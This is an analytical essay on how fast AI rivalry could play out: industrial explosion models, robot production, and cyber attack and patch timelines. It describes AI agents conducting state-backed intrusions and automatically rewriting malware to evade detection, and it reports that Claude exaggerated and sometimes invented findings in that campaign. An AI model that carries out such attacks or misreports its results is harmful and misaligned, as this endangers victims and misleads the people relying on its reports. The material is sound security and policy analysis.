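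Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI's effects will take decades relies heavily on slow adoption and caution around trials. Those are the delays that a rival acting without permission could most easily avoid. For such a rival, the argument that industry sets the pace has to rest on physical delays and on results that nobody can speed up.

### Averages and the fastest actor

Figures such as the forty years for electrification describe a whole economy, but in a contest the fastest actor may set the pace for everyone else. *Lab vs. Life* presents a version of this argument on behalf of those who expect rapid change: nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that disregard rules, as Uber disregarded taxi laws, could out-compete more careful organisations.

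Some simple arithmetic shows how misleading an average can be. Suppose 100 rivals each adopt a technology at a random time, independently and with the same chance every week, and that the average wait is 20 years. Half of them will have adopted it after about 14 years. The expected wait for the first, however, is only 20/100 of a year, or about ten weeks. In general, if $N$ rivals have an average wait of $\mu$ and all of them must first sit through a fixed delay $f$, the expected time until the first one adopts is

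$$f + \frac{\mu}{N}.$$

If each rival must wait three years for a new power supply before it can begin, the fastest will take about three years and ten weeks. Competition among many rivals gets rid of delays that vary from one to another, such as those caused by a cautious board, but not delays that all of them share. Real adoption times are neither independent nor so evenly random, but the reply still weakens claims about slow organisations much more than claims about slow construction.

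*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. It warns the United States and its allies against slowing their defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

*AI as profoundly abnormal technology* (2025), by the team that forecast very rapid AI progress in *AI 2027*, argues that caution is also less common than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. It describes an untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The example shows that a firm can release a flawed system widely and keep its users. It is weaker evidence about power grids or hospitals, where errors do obvious physical harm and regulators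 can intervene.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor answer

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They say measured use is much lower than the headline numbers suggest. This is a good answer about the economy, but it matters less in a conflict, where one determined user may be enough.

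Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that recklessness wins. Among four self-driving car companies, they observe, Waymo was the most careful and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its licence, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, also aggressive, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They think safety helped cause success. But four companies are a small sample, and the mechanism needs a regulator able to revoke a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor name social media as an industry that did not follow this pattern, partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular product. An attack that nobody can attribute would escape punishment for the same reason.

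They argue that careless adoption of AI mostly hurts the country that allows it, so governments have little reason to race each other. They contrast nuclear power, which had no arms race, with nuclear weapons, which did. Their argument covers accidents in civilian uses and expressly excludes cyber attacks on foreign countries. It therefore does not contradict the machine-speed position on war, and anyone who cites the essay against that position also needs Lindsay's argument or a similar one.

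Narayanan and Kapoor agree with those who fear a flash war that requiring a person to approve every AI action usually fails, because the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They expect people to keep control by other means, such as audits, monitoring and circuit breakers. They argue that few tasks need superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools while people run the system as a whole. That works when one organisation owns the whole system, as with a reactor, but rivals have no common operator. Newman reduces the thesis to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will not abandon caution, but in a rivalry the least cautious side can make that choice for both.

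The *AI 2027* team's deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this loop will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that present estimates of what AI can't do become irrelevant. In a joint piece for Asterisk magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one camp still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps with superintelligence and nanofactories, while the other expected gradual, year-on-year economic improvement. Scott Alexander, a member of the *AI 2027* team, later proposed a measure for part of the dispute in *My AI Opinions* (2026). His "diffusion gap" is the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and he thinks it could be very short.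 The measure covers the whole economy, though, and a rival might need AI in only a few hundred jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their response holds for a system that only rewrites its own code, since better code alone does not speed up construction. It is weaker for a system that uses its new abilities to design machines that build faster, because the limits, though still external, would no longer be fixed.

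## The case that industrial limits hold only for a while

Industry depends on human workers, who cannot be manufactured as machines can. If robots controlled by AI systems could do all the work in mines, factories and building sites, including making more robots, production could feed its own growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, calls this an industrial explosion. The third position, that industrial limits are temporary, depends on such an explosion. Its effect on AI rivalry would depend on how long today's delays last and how fast arsenals could grow afterwards.

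### Directed workers, robot factories, nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI systems direct it. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system watch the job and give advice. They estimate that this guidance would about double each worker's output, that better-run organisations would triple output, and that people who had lost office jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these gains multiply to roughly a tenfold rise in output, which Davidson and Hadshar expect within a few years, according to the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*. The estimate looks high, because twice as many workers sharing the same machines would not make twice as many goods.

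Robots then replace the manual workers. No single robot would have to copy itself, since a network of factories could make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly such a network could double with today's physical technology:

- In 2022 American manufacturers added value worth about half of their physical capital. If all of it had gone into new capital, the capital would have doubled in about two years. Running day and night under AI management might cut this to a year or less.
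- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Somebody also has to build the factories that make the robots, which brings the estimate back to about a year.

The final estimate in the paper's main text is a doubling time of roughly a year, although the appendix ends with a more cautious "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

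The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything from very small parts. Small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. Flies show that physics allows such speeds, but they only make more flies. Nobody has shown how to design a machine that reproduces as fast as a fly and can also build other things, such as missiles.

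Robots would get cheaper as manufacturers gained experience, which would speed up growth between these stages. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. After just under six years, the number of robots would have doubled 18 times, to about 260,000 times the starting number, and the next doubling would take less than six days. The estimates of how quickly costs fall with experience come from ordinary industries, and they may not hold over so large an increase.

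Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later than the rapid growth of AI capability, and to run more slowly at first. Mental work is easier to automate because it produces more data and avoids the complications of the physical world. Robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years by their guess, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. And a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies immediately, while making millions of good robots would take years. If they are right, rivals would spend some years with superhuman planners and hackers but with factories and arsenals much like today's.

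### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also arrives at a doubling time of about a year, using much more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI systems and robots can do all human work but that technology otherwise stays the same. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

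Let $x$ be the list of what every industry produces in a year. Industries use up some of this output as inputs ($Ax$), some replaces worn-out equipment ($Dx$), some becomes new equipment and buildings ($B\dot{x}$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which output is growing), and people consume the rest ($c$):

$$x = Ax + Dx + B\dot{x} + c.$$

To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate $g$, which gives

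$$x - Ax - Dx = gBx.$$

The left side is what remains of industry's output after running costs and repairs, and the right side is the new capital industry needs to grow at rate $g$. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate that satisfies such an equation. For the American tables, output at that rate doubles roughly every year.

The rate is so high because an automated economy can reinvest nearly all its output. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and there would be no one to staff extra factories. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

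He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate. But his technical write-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives a doubling time of just over two years when robots and computing both cost ten times as much, compared with about 1.2 years on the central estimate.

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials tied up in a half-built factory could have been producing more machines. A toy case shows how much. Suppose each machine yields 0.7 of a new machine a year, and new machines start work at once. The stock then grows at a rate of $r = 0.7$ and doubles in $\ln 2 / 0.7$, or about one year. Now suppose that each new machine takes six months to enter service. The machines arriving today come from the stock of six months ago, which was smaller by a factor of $e^{-0.5r}$, so the growth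 rate has to satisfy

$$r = 0.7e^{-0.5r}.$$

The solution is a continuous growth rate of about 0.535 per year, so the stock of machines doubles in about 1.3 years. A six-month delay adds less than four months to each doubling, because machines already in service keep making others during the delay.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* does the same for the whole economy, with factories running about as hard as they would in a national emergency. Delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, plus mines that need twice as much capital, lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years.

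### The slow first doubling

An economy can grow that fast only if it already consists mostly of machine makers, metalworks and builders, and today's economy does not. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift industry by industry while holding consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes far less of both than rapid growth would need. Energy is the slowest essential industry to grow, since it is already large and takes a lot of capital to expand. Binder therefore uses it as a measure of the economy's overall size.

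| Energy output reaches | Factories used as now | Factories run at emergency intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction delays. With plausible delays and saving rates, the first doubling takes four to five years even at emergency intensity, and the second takes roughly half as long.

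Binder counts time from full automation and assumes that investors respond immediately. But a slow response would add less delay than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, an economy doubles in about five years if it puts 13% of its output into the automated sector, and in about twelve if it puts in only 0.1%. The automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output, so the first investments matter less over time.

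Binder also draws on the turnpike theorem, under which a planner with enough time should build up general capacity first and switch to the desired product near the end. In an arms race, a government expecting war next year should therefore make weapons now, while one expecting war in ten years should make machine tools first. The second government might look fairly harmless until it switched to weapons.

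### How fast factories can make robots now

Binder's economy needs tens of millions of robots within a few years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many robots factories were actually making.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
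| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They place little weight on the humanoid trend. It starts from a tiny number, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because few humanoids can yet do useful work.

Denain and Rivière used wars to estimate how much sudden demand could speed up production. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. American and European output of artillery shells was flat until Russia's war on Ukraine created demand, then grew 1.7-fold a year. From the most comparable cases, they conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, that would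 mean doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

Even in wartime, though, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. American workers were eventually turning out B-24 bombers at a rate of about one an hour, but EconTalk's *How Did America Build the Arsenal of Democracy?* (2025), an interview with the engineer Brian Potter, stresses how much depended on early preparation.

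Drones are the main exception to the rule that factories must be built before production can grow. Ukraine began making first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using an onboard camera, in small workshops, and its output passed two million a year. A rival that needs only cheap drones can therefore expand much sooner than one that needs aircraft or humanoid robots.

A new humanoid factory takes six to nine months in China if everything goes well, and more often 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes over two years, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year even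 if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold under strong demand.

If that demand arrived at the end of 2027, they would expect factories to be making at least 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would take about 20 very large factories, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. A big economy could supply that many workers, so time and the supply of gears would limit production in the early years, rather than labor.

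Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. They mostly set aside robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Binder compared his own projection with theirs and found the two broadly similar until the wider economy starts to expand. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what happens after the first few years, when past production surges are a poor guide.

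### Full automation, law and trade

Binder's result depends on AI being able to do all human work. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, grants that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but thinks it provides very little evidence about how likely one is. Automation might also come gradually. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which automation takes 20 years and economic growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Even at 18%, output would take about four years to double.

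A few hard-to-automate tasks could also hold back everything else. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour stays necessary, even with unlimited computing power, if one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can take it on. Production could then grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. This works if the remaining task is packing boxes, but it's less convincing if the task requires a rare skill that takes ten years to learn.

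But automation may not need to cover the whole economy. According to Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation*, it might be enough for AI systems to produce ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. A state preparing for war has even less reason to automate consumer services.

Binder argues that a legal ban would move the factories to another country, and that some country would always be tempted to allow them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that military incentives will push construction beyond its current pace. These are good reasons to doubt that law could prevent an industrial explosion forever. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. In a rivalry, however, a delay of a few years can still decide who leads,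 since he calculates that a two-year head start means four times the production.

The calculation also largely takes materials and trade for granted. Minerals are a minor obstacle, since mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger one, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that building up four times today's capital would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years for an economy that runs on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Commenters on Part 1 disputed whether chip factories could expand fast enough.

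Trade is harder to replace, because no country makes everything it needs. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson supposes for illustration that a sudden break in trade would cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubles every year could make up that loss in about 19 months, provided it could still grow. A country that lost its only source of an essential part might not grow at all until it learned to make the part itself.

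### What attacks would do to the growth rate

Neither Binder nor Davidson and Hadshar model an enemy who bombs the factories. The toy case is easy to extend. If the enemy destroys a share $a$ of the working machines each year, the growth rate becomes

$$r = 0.7e^{-0.5r} - a.$$

| Machines destroyed per year, for every ten in service | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 1.8 years |
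| 5 | 4.6 years |
| 7 | never |

Steady attacks do much more lasting damage than one large strike. A single attack that destroyed half of everything, including unfinished machines, would set the builder back one doubling, or about 1.3 years, and growth would then resume at the old rate. To stop growth, the attacker has to keep destroying machines as fast as the survivors replace them. That gets harder each year if the stock of machines is growing and the attacker's arsenal isn't.

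The toy case treats all machines as interchangeable, which makes the defender look stronger than it would be. A real attacker would look for the plants that many others depend on and that take longest to replace. The economist Michael Hudson, in Naked Capitalism's *Michael Hudson and Steve Keen* (2026), gives the example of Qatar's natural gas liquefaction plants, which took four years to build and supplied gas and helium to much of the world before Iran bombed them in 2026.

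Automation might also create weaknesses. If the same control software ran thousands of factories, one successful intrusion could stop many of them at once, and no human staff would be there to run them by hand. However, Forethought's interview with Binder explains why a fast-growing economy would favour cheap, disposable infrastructure, which should also be easier to spread out and replace.

### What a two-year lead would be worth

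Binder's factor of four assumes a doubling time of one year. With the toy case's doubling time of 1.3 years, a two-year lead gives a factor of about 2.9. Near the start the factor is less than two, because in Binder's model energy output cannot double in the first two years after full automation. Production also takes time to turn into military power, so a country whose factories have just overtaken its rival's may still have the smaller arsenal.

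The lead can widen if the two sides save at different rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* compares two countries of equal size, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much. This may favour authoritarian governments, which can more easily hold down consumption. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an interview with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether such governments could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one. It also suggests that having double a rival's economic output could amount to 30 years of technological advantage. That estimate seems to be based on recent growth, with output doubling about every 30 years, and it is a loose way to compare military strength.

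Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that growth could also speed up as an economy gets larger, which would keep widening an early lead. But other countries can trade with one another, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. They can also copy its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would probably earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers, who would then have the new robots too. Davidson finds this objection fairly convincing and thinks a leading country would need a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

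In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argues that even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. That is a large condition, because a government that expects its rival to be four times as productive in a few years has a reason to strike while the two are still close, unless nuclear weapons deter it. Industrial growth could therefore provoke a very fast attack even if the growth itself is slow.

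### Where the three positions part

The three positions disagree on four points.

1. **Whether a rival can make a decisive move with software or money alone.** If an attack on networks or banks can settle a contest, production rates hardly matter. The machine-speed position is strongest if such moves exist. Defenders of the industrial position expect the victim to repair the damage and carry on.
2. **How far existing stocks carry a physical move.** The industrial position needs wars to last longer than the stocks do, or needs the stocks to be too small to win with.
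3. **How fast stocks can grow.** On present evidence, the answer is slowly for the first few years, even with full automation. The third position depends on the years after that, on which there is no direct evidence. Cheap drones are a partial exception because their makers can expand without large factories.
4. **Whether slow stages give people usable time.** A factory that takes a year to build gives other governments a year's warning only if they can see it, understand what it is for and agree on a response. A plant that makes delivery robots this year may be able to make weapons next year, and by the time its purpose is obvious most of the warning time has gone.

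## How fast cyber attacks and defences move

The easiest part of the dispute to study is whether a rival could settle a contest by attacking computers alone, because machine-speed cyber attacks go back more than twenty years.

In a cyber attack, the attacker finds a weakness, enters one computer, spreads to others, and steals or sabotages something. The victim then has to recover. Entry, spread and sabotage can each take seconds. Finding a weakness and recovering usually take days, and often months.

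### Fast entry, slow detection

The 22-second median for passing access from one criminal group to another applies to only a minority of attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), 9% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 involved a hand-off, up from 4% in 2022. The median also covers only the time until the second group has access, which may be well before it does anything. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), tools installed in advance let the second group start whenever it likes. In one 2025 case, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. That group later destroyed the victim's backups and installed ransomware.

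CrowdStrike measures how fast intruders spread by "breakout time", the time from an intruder's entry to its first move to another machine. In criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry. A technician with authority to disconnect machines might act in time to prevent a 29-minute breakout if an alarm arrived at once, but nobody could act in time to prevent one that took 27 seconds.

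Kutscher's median of 14 days from entry to detection is hundreds of times longer than the average breakout. The median has fallen from 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *Initial Access Handoff Shrinks From Hours to 22 Seconds* (Kovacs, 2026). Victims who found the intruder themselves took about nine days, while those who learned of it from outsiders took 25. In 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers revealed the intrusion themselves to demand a ransom. The median was 122 days for espionage, where attackers make no such demand.

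Mandiant and CrowdStrike sell protection against the attacks they time, and they mostly see attacks serious enough for someone to hire them. Their figures are also weak evidence about AI, because breakout times do not show whether an attack used a fixed script or an AI system that can choose a new step when the old one fails. A fixed script can copy itself to another machine in a second by repeating steps that its author chose years ago.

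### Attacks that begin before the fix

When software makers learn of a flaw, they publish a patch, a correction that users have to install. Mandiant's "time-to-exploit" is the gap between the patch and the first known attack that used the flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) explains that a positive figure means defenders had some time to install the patch. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, which means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was published.

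An average of minus seven days does not mean that attackers usually beat the patch by a week. Suppose spies use one flaw secretly for 60 days before its patch appears, and criminals exploit three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs. The average is

$$\frac{-60 + 5 + 10 + 17}{4} = -7,$$

although defenders had time to patch three of the four. The average also leaves out every flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, which is the great majority. And the dates are rough. In an article on the 2023 figures, CPO Magazine notes that the date of the first attack is often secret, or known only to the nearest month or quarter.

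The number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, has not been rising. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The average therefore seems to be falling more because attacks start earlier relative to the patch than because the supply of secret flaws is growing.

Repairs have not sped up to match. The testing firm Edgescan, cited by Analytics Drift, found that organisations took an average of 74 days to fix a serious flaw. This can't be added to the seven days to give a typical exposure, because the seven days covers only flaws that attackers used, while the 74 days covers all serious flaws. But any organisation that takes ten weeks to fix a flaw that attackers do want is relying on luck to avoid an attack.

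### Slammer and NotPetya

The fastest recorded spread of a cyber attack involved no AI. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began copying itself between computers that ran Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in just over two minutes. The worm's own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it, but it still reached 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

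The Slammer worm spread faster than any institution could respond, but most of the harm was easy to undo. Cash machines stopped working and airlines delayed flights. However, Slammer destroyed no files and existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. Network operators could block its traffic while administrators installed a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

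NotPetya was much harder to undo, because it scrambled data in a way that no ransom payment could reverse. In June 2017 it reached its first victims through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, which the attackers had been able to tamper with since at least April. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. According to Andy Greenberg in Wired, NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

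After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. A power cut in Ghana had disconnected one machine, preserving the only clean copy of a vital user directory. Without that copy, recovery might have taken longer. The US government put the worldwide damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Yet Ukraine's government and army kept working, and the attack did not visibly change the course of the war.

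These two cases suggest that defenders will struggle to stop an attack while it spreads, but have a moderately good chance of recovering afterwards. However, both happened before it became common, by 2025, for attackers to target a victim's backups first. If NotPetya had reached the machine in Ghana, it would have done the same damage in the same 45 seconds, but Maersk would have needed much longer to recover.

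### Intrusions run by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that used the company's Claude model to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run it. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

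The timings bear on the argument that rivals will drop human approval because it slows them down. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operator therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the working time, and removing that step would have saved no more than that. These figures exclude any time Claude spent waiting for an operator who was asleep or busy, which could easily exceed ten minutes. Apart from any such waiting, the attackers lost little speed by keeping people in charge of the big decisions.

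Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic could see only its own model's part in the operation. It also recommends AI for defence, which gives it some interest in presenting the attack as a turning point.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that lone criminals and political activists were using AI agents to carry out attacks. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another attacker tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. People still picked the targets and reviewed the stolen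 data.

One Russian espionage group used AI agents to test whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild any that was detected. Each new detection rule used to gain defenders time, because attackers had to rewrite their tools by hand. If the rewriting is automatic, a rule that takes a security team weeks to get approved may be useless by the time it is in place. Anthropic says this could happen "at least in theory", but does not report how often it did.

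None of those intrusions used Anthropic's strongest models. When the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working tools and combine those tools into complete attacks. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the model exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks that would take human professionals days (OODA Loop, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

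Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on whether the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been exaggerated, as sceptics suspected. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to this search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily inspected software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

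AI models' improvement at exploiting flaws matters for timing because anyone can locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch. Attackers then have to turn the flaw into an attack before everyone has updated. A model that does this in hours takes away most of the time defenders used to have after a patch. Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

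For now, AI models still benefit from skilled users. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), one expert says Mythos-like models work best with an equally skilled person. Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks adds that attackers will learn to use the models more easily than defenders will, because attackers are already experts at exploiting software.

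### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs around 70% of the world's websites. In 2026 researchers found two flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Defenders then raced to fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A security audit finds early signs of one flaw, but nobody can show how to exploit it |
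| Early August 2026 | The security firm Calif builds a working attack with the help of an OpenAI model |
| August to October | A small group prepares the fix in secret |
| 17 October | Amazon sees the first attempted attack |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers appear on forums, and Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October | The company Chainguard releases corrected software six hours early, the official patches follow, and mass attack attempts begin |
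| November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix |

The slowest stage was the two years before August. According to the PHP Foundation, work stalled and restarted for months because each possible repair risked breaking other people's software, the security team decided by consensus, and its members feared shipping the wrong choice (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Ten weeks of secret work followed, involving about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A better AI programmer could have shortened those ten weeks, but it would have helped less during the two years, when the team lacked agreement and any proof that the flaw was dangerous.

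After the patches came out, much of the delay was administrative. Website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Some governments took the faster option of switching services off. Dowling (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* that 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the patches.

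The feared wave of break-ins did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this partly to secrecy, which mostly held until the biggest hosting companies had the fix, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In the second week, the security researcher Adrian Sanabria knew of attacks on decoy servers but no breaches, and as far as he could tell, none of the publicly available attack code worked.

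By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole response had been an overreaction. The quiet month doesn't settle the question, because we would expect one whether the flaws were nearly harmless in practice or the hurried patching worked. The attempt on 17 October is harder to dismiss, because whoever made it had either stolen the secret or found the flaws independently at least four days before most of the world could do anything about them.

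### Access prepared long before use

The fastest attacks often rely on access the attacker set up long before. Mandiant found that one backdoor, a hidden way back into a network, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many victims keep records of network activity for only 90 days, so by the time they find the backdoor, they can no longer tell how the intruder got in or what else the intruder accessed.

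States also prepare for sabotage by gaining access to networks long in advance. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was positioning itself to disrupt those networks in a crisis. With access already in place, an attack might take only a minute to order and carry out.

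A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit followed the same pattern over a shorter time. In early February 2025, hackers prepared by breaking into the computer of a developer at Safe, a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. On 21 February they stole about $1.46 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea. A year later, CrowdStrike described the theft as the largest financial theft ever reported.

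A cryptocurrency transfer usually becomes final within an hour, and no bank can cancel it afterwards. Almost no institution can react quickly enough to stop a theft once the transfer has begun, so the victim's best chance is to recognise the thieves' preparations in the weeks or months before.

### Faster patching and its price

The obvious defence is to install patches automatically as soon as they are released, but few organisations manage this. Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean time to breach* cites a survey in which half of organisations either took five days or more to patch or could not say how long they took. Some of the delay is due to neglect and some to testing, which is needed because a bad patch can do as much harm as an attack.

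In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. Attackers can also use automatic updates to spread malware, as they did with NotPetya, and customers who install every update within minutes will install a malicious one just as quickly.

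Whether an organisation should test first depends on how fast attackers are. Say that testing a patch for $t$ days lowers the chance that it causes an outage from $q_0$ to $q_t$, that an outage costs $D$, and that each day without the patch brings a chance $h$ of an attack that costs $L$. Testing is worthwhile if

$$(q_0 - q_t)\,D > h\,t\,L.$$

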